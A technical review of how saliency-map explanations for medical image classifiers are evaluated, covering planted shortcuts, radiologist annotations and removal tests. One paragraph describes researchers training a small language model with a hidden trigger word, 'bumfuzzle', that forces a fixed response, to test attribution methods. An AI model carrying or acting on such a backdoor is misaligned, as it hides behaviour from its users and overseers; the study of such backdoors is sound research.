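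A saliency map succeeds if more than half of its attribution lies on the objects that matter for that image. Under the simple rules, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT succeeded on average, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Every method got worse as the researchers added irrelevant objects, even though the rule stayed the same. All the methods scored lower under the complex rules, and only one, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded on every combination for any of those rules. The maps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a reader could not have told from them which rule the network followed.

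The black background probably helped methods such as integrated gradients, which gives black pixels no attribution when its baseline is black. When Kim and colleagues replaced the background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below the threshold, even for the simple rules. They regard scores on their benchmark as a rough upper limit on a method's scores on more complicated images.

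### Planting a shortcut and verifying that the model uses it

To plant a shortcut in medical images, researchers usually add a marker to one class of training images. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted signals were a small text tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, the researchers pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network on the altered dataset.

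A network may not use a tag that is present in its training data, so Adebayo and colleagues tested whether it did. They pasted the tag onto untagged images that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many moved to the pre-puberty class. If more than 85% moved, they treated the network as relying on the tag. The normal networks they trained for comparison had rates below 10% for every class and every planted signal.

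Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, checked for each image whether the network relied on the planted shortcut. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three artefacts to some of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a dark area covering part of the lower image. They scored an explanation only if adding or removing the artefact reversed the network's prediction for that X-ray.

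This test gives stronger evidence about the individual image, but it selects the images that the artefact influenced most. A shortcut that raised a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 40% would not reverse the prediction at the usual threshold of 50%, so the test would leave that patient out.

The two teams also score the explanations differently. Adebayo and colleagues compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. If a network uses both the tag and the bones of the hand, a faithful map scores lower for showing the bones. Sun and colleagues avoid this by measuring only how much of the artefact falls within the map's top 10% of pixels. A random map would score about 0.1, and highlighting other areas lowers the score only if it pushes the artefact out of the top 10%. They also check whether the map changes when the artefact changes the prediction.

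### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation: feature attributions, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation (TCAV) measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", which the user defines by collecting example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

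They tested whether an explanation would reveal a shortcut to someone who knew about it, whether it would alert someone who did not, and whether it would raise a false alarm about a normal network. For feature attributions, they used SSIM to measure how similar the maps were. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled the ideal map of the tag alone. Each cell gives the value for the network that relied on the tag, then the value for the normal network.

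| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Every method highlighted the tag to some extent when the network used it. But the maps for normal networks resembled the tag almost as much, and on the dog photographs the gradient highlighted the tag more clearly for the network that did not use it. So a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the network used it.

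The attributions mostly failed on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21. Guided Backpropagation, the best method for the tag, had the lowest score.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between the networks with and without the shortcut. Training-point ranking had the same limitation. A tagged test image brought up tagged training images, but the user had to know to choose a tagged test image. The usual quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, even improved when the network relied on the shortcut.

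The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so participants became more doubtful but did not reject the model. Warning participants about possible shortcuts lowered the median to 2 for TCAV and left it at 3 for the other two. The participants were not clinicians, but experiments with clinicians have also had difficulty getting people to notice a biased model.

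In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues criticised the similarity measure, SSIM, that Adebayo and colleagues used. Cardozo's team tested it with two artificial heatmaps, one that marked the shortcut perfectly and one of random noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the perfect map scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. This makes the small differences in the table harder to interpret, although the study with 200 people did not depend on SSIM.

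Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. They trained 200 networks on simple generated shapes, 100 with a shortcut and 100 without, and used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. On explanations from the remaining 60 networks, the classifier was right about 80% of the time for heatmaps when the shortcut was a small square, and 89% of the time for influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% even on heatmaps of images that lacked the square but belonged to the class it had marked.

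So explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people do not see. But a hospital could not easily use this method, because training the classifier would require many networks already known to have or lack the shortcut. A hospital that knew the shortcut that well could test its model for it directly.

### Which methods found the markers on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues had more success than Adebayo and colleagues, partly because they tested different methods. They compared Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and predicts from those maps, with five ways of explaining a standard network. They varied the share of positive training images with an artefact from none to all. The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion, so the networks' AUC rose with that share, almost to 1, and the most compromised networks appeared to perform best.

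SHAP found the hospital tag very reliably but had trouble with the vertical lines. SHAP hides patches of the image, and one patch can cover a small tag completely, whereas a line runs through many patches. Hiding the tag is also close to how Sun and colleagues verified that the network relied on it, so SHAP's success with the tag is not surprising. Attri-Net had the most balanced results across the three artefacts. Guided Backpropagation marked the artefact about as strongly in a network that had never seen it in training as in one that had.

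These results support using SHAP or Attri-Net to check for a suspected marker. They do not show that a radiologist would notice an unsuspected one, because researchers must know where the marker is to calculate the score.

A later study, *Attri-Net* (2024), added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the classifier's overall explanation for that diagnosis, so a developer could have spotted it without knowing what to look for. It also appeared faintly in the explanation for oedema (fluid build-up), although the researchers had not added it to that class. The two conditions often occur together, so the classifier may have learned to use the text as a shortcut for both.

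### How researchers exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Explanations have also helped find shortcuts that nobody planted. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often with all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that such networks had learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from. They trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. According to a report by the university's Allen School (2021), accuracy fell by half.

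That drop suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also several possible shortcuts: the tokens that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Janizek warned that a network can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

The maps alone could not establish that the networks relied on these areas, so the team altered the images (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). They used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The original classifiers usually misclassified the altered images, so at least some of the changes affected the prediction. Because a generative network can change several things at once, the team also swapped only the written markers between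 a positive and a negative X-ray. This confirmed that the classifiers' performance depended on the markers.

The saliency maps were useful here because the researchers already had reason to distrust the models and could test what the maps suggested. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can highlight a tag that the network does not use, so a highlighted token would have been weak evidence without the outside X-rays and the edited images.

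### Planted markers and subtler shortcuts

A text tag is easy to test for because it is small, visible and always in roughly the same place, but many real shortcuts have none of these properties. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, the positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three collections, curated by medical professionals, did not have these shortcuts.

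Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap has no obvious place to show it. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might highlight the ribs and the edges of the lungs, where blurring has the most effect, and a radiologist could conclude from this that the network was examining the anatomy. The closest planted shortcut is the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, where success with the tag did not predict success with the blurred backgrounds.

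How researchers train a model to use a planted signal also affects the result. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "bumfuzzle". Both did so in every test, but one had been trained more aggressively, which greatly reduced its ability to solve maths problems. Removing words one at a time and recording the effect assigned the trigger word all the attribution in that version but only 8% in the other, where no other method did better. A method's high score on a model built to depend on one signal may therefore be a poor guide to how the method performs on a model that has learned the signal alongside everything else.

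Explanations that generate images may be better suited to finding unexpected shortcuts. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) produces synthetic X-rays that show what a model associates with a diagnosis. If a catheter appears in the image for pneumonia, a radiologist can recognise it as a sign of treatment, even without having suspected it. A change in sharpness would be harder to recognise.

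The shortcut-detecting networks can measure such a change, but only for properties that someone has thought to test. Because they examine the data rather than the diagnostic model, they can show that a shortcut is available but not whether the model uses it. To test that, a hospital could adjust only the sharpness of its own X-rays and see whether the predictions change.

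## Comparing explanations with experts' annotations

For a hospital's own classifier, researchers have no planted markers or generated lesions to check heatmaps against, but radiologists can outline the abnormalities on a set of images. Researchers can then measure how well a heatmap matches the outlines. This tests whether the heatmap is plausible to experts, but it doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful to the model.

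### Three scores for one heatmap

A heatmap gives every pixel a value, but an outline only separates inside from outside. To compare the two, researchers usually set a threshold and treat every pixel above it as highlighted. Intersection over union (IoU) is then the area shared by the highlighted and outlined regions, divided by the total area they cover together.

Two other common scores need no threshold. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the outline, and the hit rate is the proportion of maps that are hits. The share in mask is the proportion of a map's total attribution that lies inside the outline, as in the tests with artificial lesions.

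Suppose we divide an X-ray into 100 equal squares, and a radiologist outlines an opacity that covers six of them. The heatmap has a value of 1.0 in one of those six squares, 0.8 in the other five, 0.6 in 14 squares around the outline, and 0.1 in the remaining 80.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | The brightest square is inside | Hit |
| IoU, threshold 0.7 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
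| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 6/20 | 0.30 |
| Share in mask | 5.0/21.4 | 0.23 |

The map scores perfectly on two of these measures and poorly on the other two. The share in mask is low because the faint values in the 80 distant squares add up to 8.0, more than the 5.0 inside the outline. If the brightest square swapped values with a neighbour just outside the outline, the hit would become a miss, but the IoU at a threshold of 0.5 would stay at 0.30.

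The threshold matters just as much on real X-rays. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes around the regions highlighted by class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. At the usual threshold of half the map's range, the median box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. A box of that size cannot have an IoU above 0.17. Raising the threshold to three quarters of the range cut the ratio to 1.45. More boxes then reached an IoU of 0.1 (59%, up from 53%), but fewer reached 0.5 (6%, down from 14%).

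Some measures give high scores even to a blank map. *Is our attention misplaced?* counts the pixels on which the map and the annotation agree, including pixels that are blank in both. The paper reports 88% agreement for a convolutional network and 95% for a transformer on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. In the example above, the heatmap would score 86% at a threshold of 0.5, and a blank map would score 94%.

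### Seven methods against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta, Xiaotong Gui and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists on ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), oedema, a widened space between the lungs, lung lesions, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. They left out pneumonia because doctors don't diagnose it from the X-ray alone.

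The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for every finding. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to provide a human benchmark for comparison with the maps. The team later released the reference outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset.

They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which hides one patch of the image at a time. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Chapagai and colleagues later found a similar gap on X-rays from the same collection, with hit rates of 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists.

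The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied by finding. It was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and, by 128%, for consolidation, probably because radiologists draw the borders of such findings so differently. Even for an enlarged heart, where the two groups of radiologists' outlines matched best, their average IoU was only 0.72. Grad-CAM's hit rate, which does not depend on exact borders, was significantly worse than the radiologists' for seven findings and not significantly better for any.

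The network detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain the misses. Saporta and colleagues stretched a grid of 14 × 14 cells over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 140 pixels across, much wider than many tubes. But the network may also have recognised these patients by something other than the device, and we cannot tell from the score which explanation is right.

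IoUs were higher for large findings and lower for elongated and irregularly shaped ones. *XBench* (2025), which tested seven image-text models on 36 findings, also reports weak results for small lesions and diffuse findings. Some of this is unavoidable, because a coarse highlighted region overlaps poorly with a small target and a random point is more likely to hit a large target than a small one.

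Saporta and colleagues also found that the overlap was greater when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. However, for this analysis they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off, so these predictions automatically had no overlap. The hit rate, which they calculated without blanking, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

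### Doctors' ratings and wrong predictions

How well a map matches an outline is only a proxy for a doctor's opinion of the map. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh measured both for brain tumours. A network used four types of MRI scan from each patient to classify the tumour as low-grade or high-grade, with about 88% accuracy. The team scored 16 explanation methods against outlines of the tumours. Five neurosurgical residents and one fellow also rated how closely the maps matched their own judgement. The table shows five of the methods, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

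| Method | IoU | Share in mask | Doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Input × gradient | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

The doctors rated SmoothGrad highest of all 16 methods, although only 16% of its attribution lay in the tumour. Input × gradient did much better on both share in mask and IoU, but the doctors disliked it. Across all the methods, the ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with share in mask and 0.26 with IoU. Agreement among the doctors was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had too few raters (six) and patients to establish which method doctors prefer, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat one doctor's approval as validation.

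The interviews showed that the type of scan a map highlights can matter to doctors, which the outlines don't capture. One doctor, who spent 90% of the reading time on the scan taken with a contrast agent, gave a map 75 out of 100 because it found the tumour but highlighted it on a different type of scan. Jin and colleagues therefore proposed a score that calculates the share in mask for each type of scan and gives more weight to the types whose tumour region matters more to the network's accuracy. The new score had a correlation of 0.96 with the plain share in mask and matched the doctors' ratings no better.

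The doctors tended to assume that a map showed what the network had used, and they accepted or rejected its prediction based on whether the highlighted area made sense. For 12 of the 16 methods, the maps' weighted scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from one map whether to trust the network.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined wrong predictions more closely. They produced 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even when the prediction was right, only 15% of the attribution in the best network's maps fell inside the boxes. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than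 expected by chance. A reviewer who saw the abnormality highlighted could easily mistake the wrong label for a correct one.

The map still marked the abnormality in 51% of the findings that one transformer missed, including every missed enlarged heart. The heart fills a large area in the middle of the image, so some of these matches may be accidental.

### What a low or high score can mean

As with generated data, a low score may come from the network, the explanation method or both, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their results. If a pneumonia classifier used only the hospital's metal token, a perfect explanation of it would get zero on all three scores.

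Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, demonstrated the problem by changing the network while keeping the explanation method the same. They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, then fine-tuned one copy to make its Grad-CAM maps match the CheXlocalize outlines and another to make its maps highlight everything outside them. They also trained both copies to keep predicting the diagnosis correctly.

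| Network | Widened space between the lungs: AUC | Hit rate | Atelectasis: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Maps trained to match the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Maps trained to avoid the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

For the first diagnosis, Grad-CAM would look excellent in a benchmark that used the second network and useless in one that used the third. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that the score measures the network and the explanation method together. The experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned networks used different evidence or produced different maps from the same evidence. The second possibility is more troubling, because a developer could then train a product to produce convincing heatmaps without changing how it makes a diagnosis.

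A map can also score well without depending on the network. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) had no outlines, so it measures how much of the strongest Grad-CAM attribution falls within a fixed region that roughly covers the lungs. The same picture of two bright lungs would get a perfect score for every patient and every network. Precise outlines make this harder, but Arun and colleagues found that their average of all the outlines still matched or beat most saliency methods.

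The experts may be wrong too. Oliveira and colleagues give this as their reason for building artificial lesions instead of using annotated scans. Researchers often hope that a network will find signs of disease that experts do not know about, but if it does and the explanation highlights one, the highlight counts as a mistake. Experts may also mark a feature because of a chance correlation in an old, small study, or because they have mistaken a suppressor variable for a sign of disease. An explanation that correctly leaves the feature out then scores lower. Medical opinion also changes. Oliveira and colleagues mention current doubts about whether amyloid and tau deposits in the brain cause dementia.

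Even experts who agree on a finding outline it differently. The two groups of CheXlocalize radiologists received the same instructions, but Qiu found that the benchmark group's outlines had a median area 68% of the reference group's. For the NIH X-rays, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, so nobody can measure how much radiologists would disagree.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses the shortcut objection by filtering the cases. It edits the region that the experts marked and keeps the case only if the edit shows that the region drives the model's prediction. A map that misses the region in one of these cases can be counted as wrong. But the model may rely on a token in the image as well as the lesion, and a faithful map would still score lower for highlighting the token. The filter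 also discards the cases in which the model ignores the lesion, where a faithful explanation matters most.

### Moved boxes and untrained networks

Findings tend to occur in typical places, so a map's score needs to be compared with that of an uninformed guess. Qiu scored the box around each map's highlighted region, along with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. The best of these three alternatives for each finding served as the control. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologist's box. The table gives the average proportion of correct boxes and the number of findings on which the map was significantly better than its control. It excludes findings that could be located with the control alone.

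| X-rays and method | Map's box | Moved box | Findings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, CAM | 0.49 | 0.39 | 2 of 7 |
| NIH, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.41 | 3 of 7 |
| CheXlocalize, CAM | 0.65 | 0.61 | 2 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 2 of 8 |

For an enlarged heart on the NIH X-rays, the control for CAM was right every time, so a high score on that finding is not evidence about the map's quality. On CheXlocalize, moving Grad-CAM's boxes did not lower the average score. The control can still be beaten, since the benchmark radiologists' outlines scored higher than moved copies of the same outlines on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested. The number depended on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group of radiologists served as the reference.

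An explanation can also score low and still contain real information. Grad-CAM found only 13% of the nodules on the NIH X-rays, but whenever the map's box and the moved box gave different results, the map's box was correct.

The choice of control affects whether an explanation passes the test. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used shifted, distant and randomly sized boxes as controls, along with shuffled maps. The attention maps of a medical vision-language model failed the test against the moved boxes, while Grad-CAM maps of two X-ray classifiers clearly beat shuffled maps on CheXlocalize. Qiu's control is harder to beat because it keeps the highlighted region in one piece and picks the best position for each finding.

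Researchers can use moved boxes to test whether a map adds information beyond the usual position of a finding, but to test whether the map depends on what the network learned, they need maps from an untrained network, like Oliveira and colleagues' baseline. In Arun and colleagues' study, most methods located the disease better with trained weights than with random ones, but SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients did not.

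### When the location is the requirement

Most of these objections assume that the heatmap is supposed to explain the prediction, but many companies that sell chest X-ray software use heatmaps to show radiologists where a finding is. If a device is sold to locate nodules, it fails when it highlights a metal token instead, even if the classifier did rely on the token. Comparing its heatmaps with radiologists' outlines directly tests whether it does what it is sold to do. The natural alternative for this purpose is a network trained on outlines, which located both diseases better than any saliency method in Arun and colleagues' study.

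A method that is better at locating findings can be less faithful to the classifier. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without diagnoses. PACE beat its moved boxes on five of the seven NIH findings, more than CAM or Grad-CAM did, although this advantage depends on how one draws the boxes. But when Qiu hid parts of the X-rays and recorded how the classifier's output changed, PACE matched the results worst of the three methods.

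## Removing highlighted features from real patient data

A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but not whether the model used that part of the X-ray. To find out what the model used, researchers can hide the area that a heatmap highlights and run the model again. These removal tests need no annotations or planted markers, so a hospital can run them on its own classifier and patient data. Their reference is how the model's output changes when a particular substitute replaces part of the input. The result depends heavily on the choice of substitute.

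### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two removal tests that researchers still use widely. The tests were designed to keep human judgement out of the score, since a faithful map may highlight things that a person would not outline.

The deletion test starts with the original image and the model's probability for its predicted class. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, records the new probability, and repeats this with the next group until every pixel has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better.

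Suppose we divide an X-ray into four patches and remove them in the order given by a heatmap. The model's predicted probability of pneumonia goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages of neighbouring values are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and the mean of these, 0.30, is the area under the curve. If another heatmap's order gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.61.

The insertion test instead starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur here because a sharp region on a plain background can create false evidence. An oval region may look like a balloon, for example. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred region contained.

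The two tests also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of one explanation method on 1,000 photographs. Sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, probably because a spread-out map restores more secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion, which at least begins near a real image.

### When either of two findings is enough

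Removal tests can mislead when evidence is redundant. For example, a model might predict a 90% risk of heart failure if an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or both, and a 10% risk if it shows neither. If a patient has both, hiding either one leaves the predicted risk at 90% because the other is still visible. Removing one feature at a time would therefore make both findings seem irrelevant, although hiding them together lowers the predicted risk to 10%. The Shapley value attributes 40 percentage points of the 80-point difference to each finding.

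Deletion and insertion curves remove features cumulatively, which only partly helps. The table adds two features the model ignores, the ribs and collarbones, and compares three rankings.

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, heart, ribs, collarbones | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fluid, ribs, collarbones, heart | 0.80 | 0.80 |
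| Ribs, collarbones, fluid, heart | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Deletion gives the half-right ranking in the middle row the same score as the useless one below it, because the predicted risk doesn't fall until both findings are gone. Insertion gives the half-right ranking the top score, because one finding is enough to restore it. Both scores are needed to distinguish all three rankings. If the model instead required both findings, the results of the two tests would be reversed.

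Real X-rays can be far more redundant than this. Zech and colleagues' second network could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an NIH image, so hiding several correctly highlighted regions would barely change its output.

### How masks mislead a model

A more basic problem is that a model trained on complete images has had no training on images with black squares. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the network may treat the replacement as evidence.

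In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues demonstrated this by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed more patches, a ResNet-50 network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", as if it were classifying the pattern of the masks. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

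The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with four LIME explanations: one of the ResNet itself, one of a second ResNet trained with a different seed, one of a vision transformer, and a random one. Removing the top patches changed the ResNet's predictions about equally often for all four. They then repeated the test on the transformer, which can leave patches out of its input. Its predictions changed fastest when patches were removed in the order given by its own explanation, and removing them in the random order had little effect.

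LIME also hides patches to produce its explanations, so the bias affects the explanations as well as the test. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations of the ResNet with eight different mask colours, the top patches agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in medical models. One of their transformers correctly detected a brain tumour, but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan but left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy". In a deletion test on this model, removing any area would lower confidence in the tumour, so even a random ranking would appear to have found important areas.

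They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking:

bias = Σ q log(q / p)

Here p is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to a class, q is the same share for masked inputs, and the sum runs over the classes. If a model finds tumours in half of the complete scans but in only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. The measure is imperfect because it also includes legitimate changes, such as a model finding fewer tumours when the masks cover some of them.

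Their remedy, MCal, adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model itself. It replaces the vector of class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the prediction matches the one for the complete input. On scans, medical exam questions and patient tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model on masked inputs. But MCal is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so a low bias score does not show that the adjusted model responds correctly when the tumour is hidden.

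### Seven methods on breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen found that the choice of mask largely determined whether saliency methods appeared to work at all. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans and ran the deletion test on the five that explain a particular class. They removed patches in four ways: replacing them with "black" values ten standard deviations below the average, replacing them with "white" values ten standard deviations above it, replacing them with the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations. The black and white values were outside the range found in the test scans.

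The table shows the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine the transformer's attention with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The table omits the fifth method, GMAR, because the paper reports its value with attention masking as 0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
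|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random order. These scores are close to one third, which would be the average over three classes if the model gave the same output for every masked scan, so the black patches may have overwhelmed everything else in the image. With attention masking, the two best methods scored 0.336, clearly below the 0.512 for random removal.

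Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed-intensity masks make the methods look similar to random removal. Their results support this for black patches, but with white patches the best methods still clearly beat random removal.

The ranking of the best two methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, also depended on the protocol. With attention masking, they tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from 116 scans, so it is safer to conclude only that both beat the other methods.

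Part of the other methods' lead over plain attention maps came from explaining a specific class. Plain attention maps are the same whatever the diagnosis, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for the transformer's last-layer attention.

The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans. This does not invalidate the test, since an explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking may differ for a better model. Attention masking may also leave some bias. In experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, MCal often did better than changing a transformer so that it could ignore masked patches.

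### Retraining after removal

Researchers can make masked images familiar to a model by training it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researchers ranked the pixels of every training and test image by the importance an explanation method gave them, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the explanation method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. The researchers trained five networks for each setting because results vary between runs.

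Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar masks rather than from lost information.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but under ROAR, which retrains it, all three did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal on three collections of photographs. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

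However, ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than the network that the heatmap explains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's metal token and we remove the token from every X-ray. A new network can learn to use the lungs instead and may be just as accurate, in which case ROAR would give a low score to a heatmap that correctly highlighted the token. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

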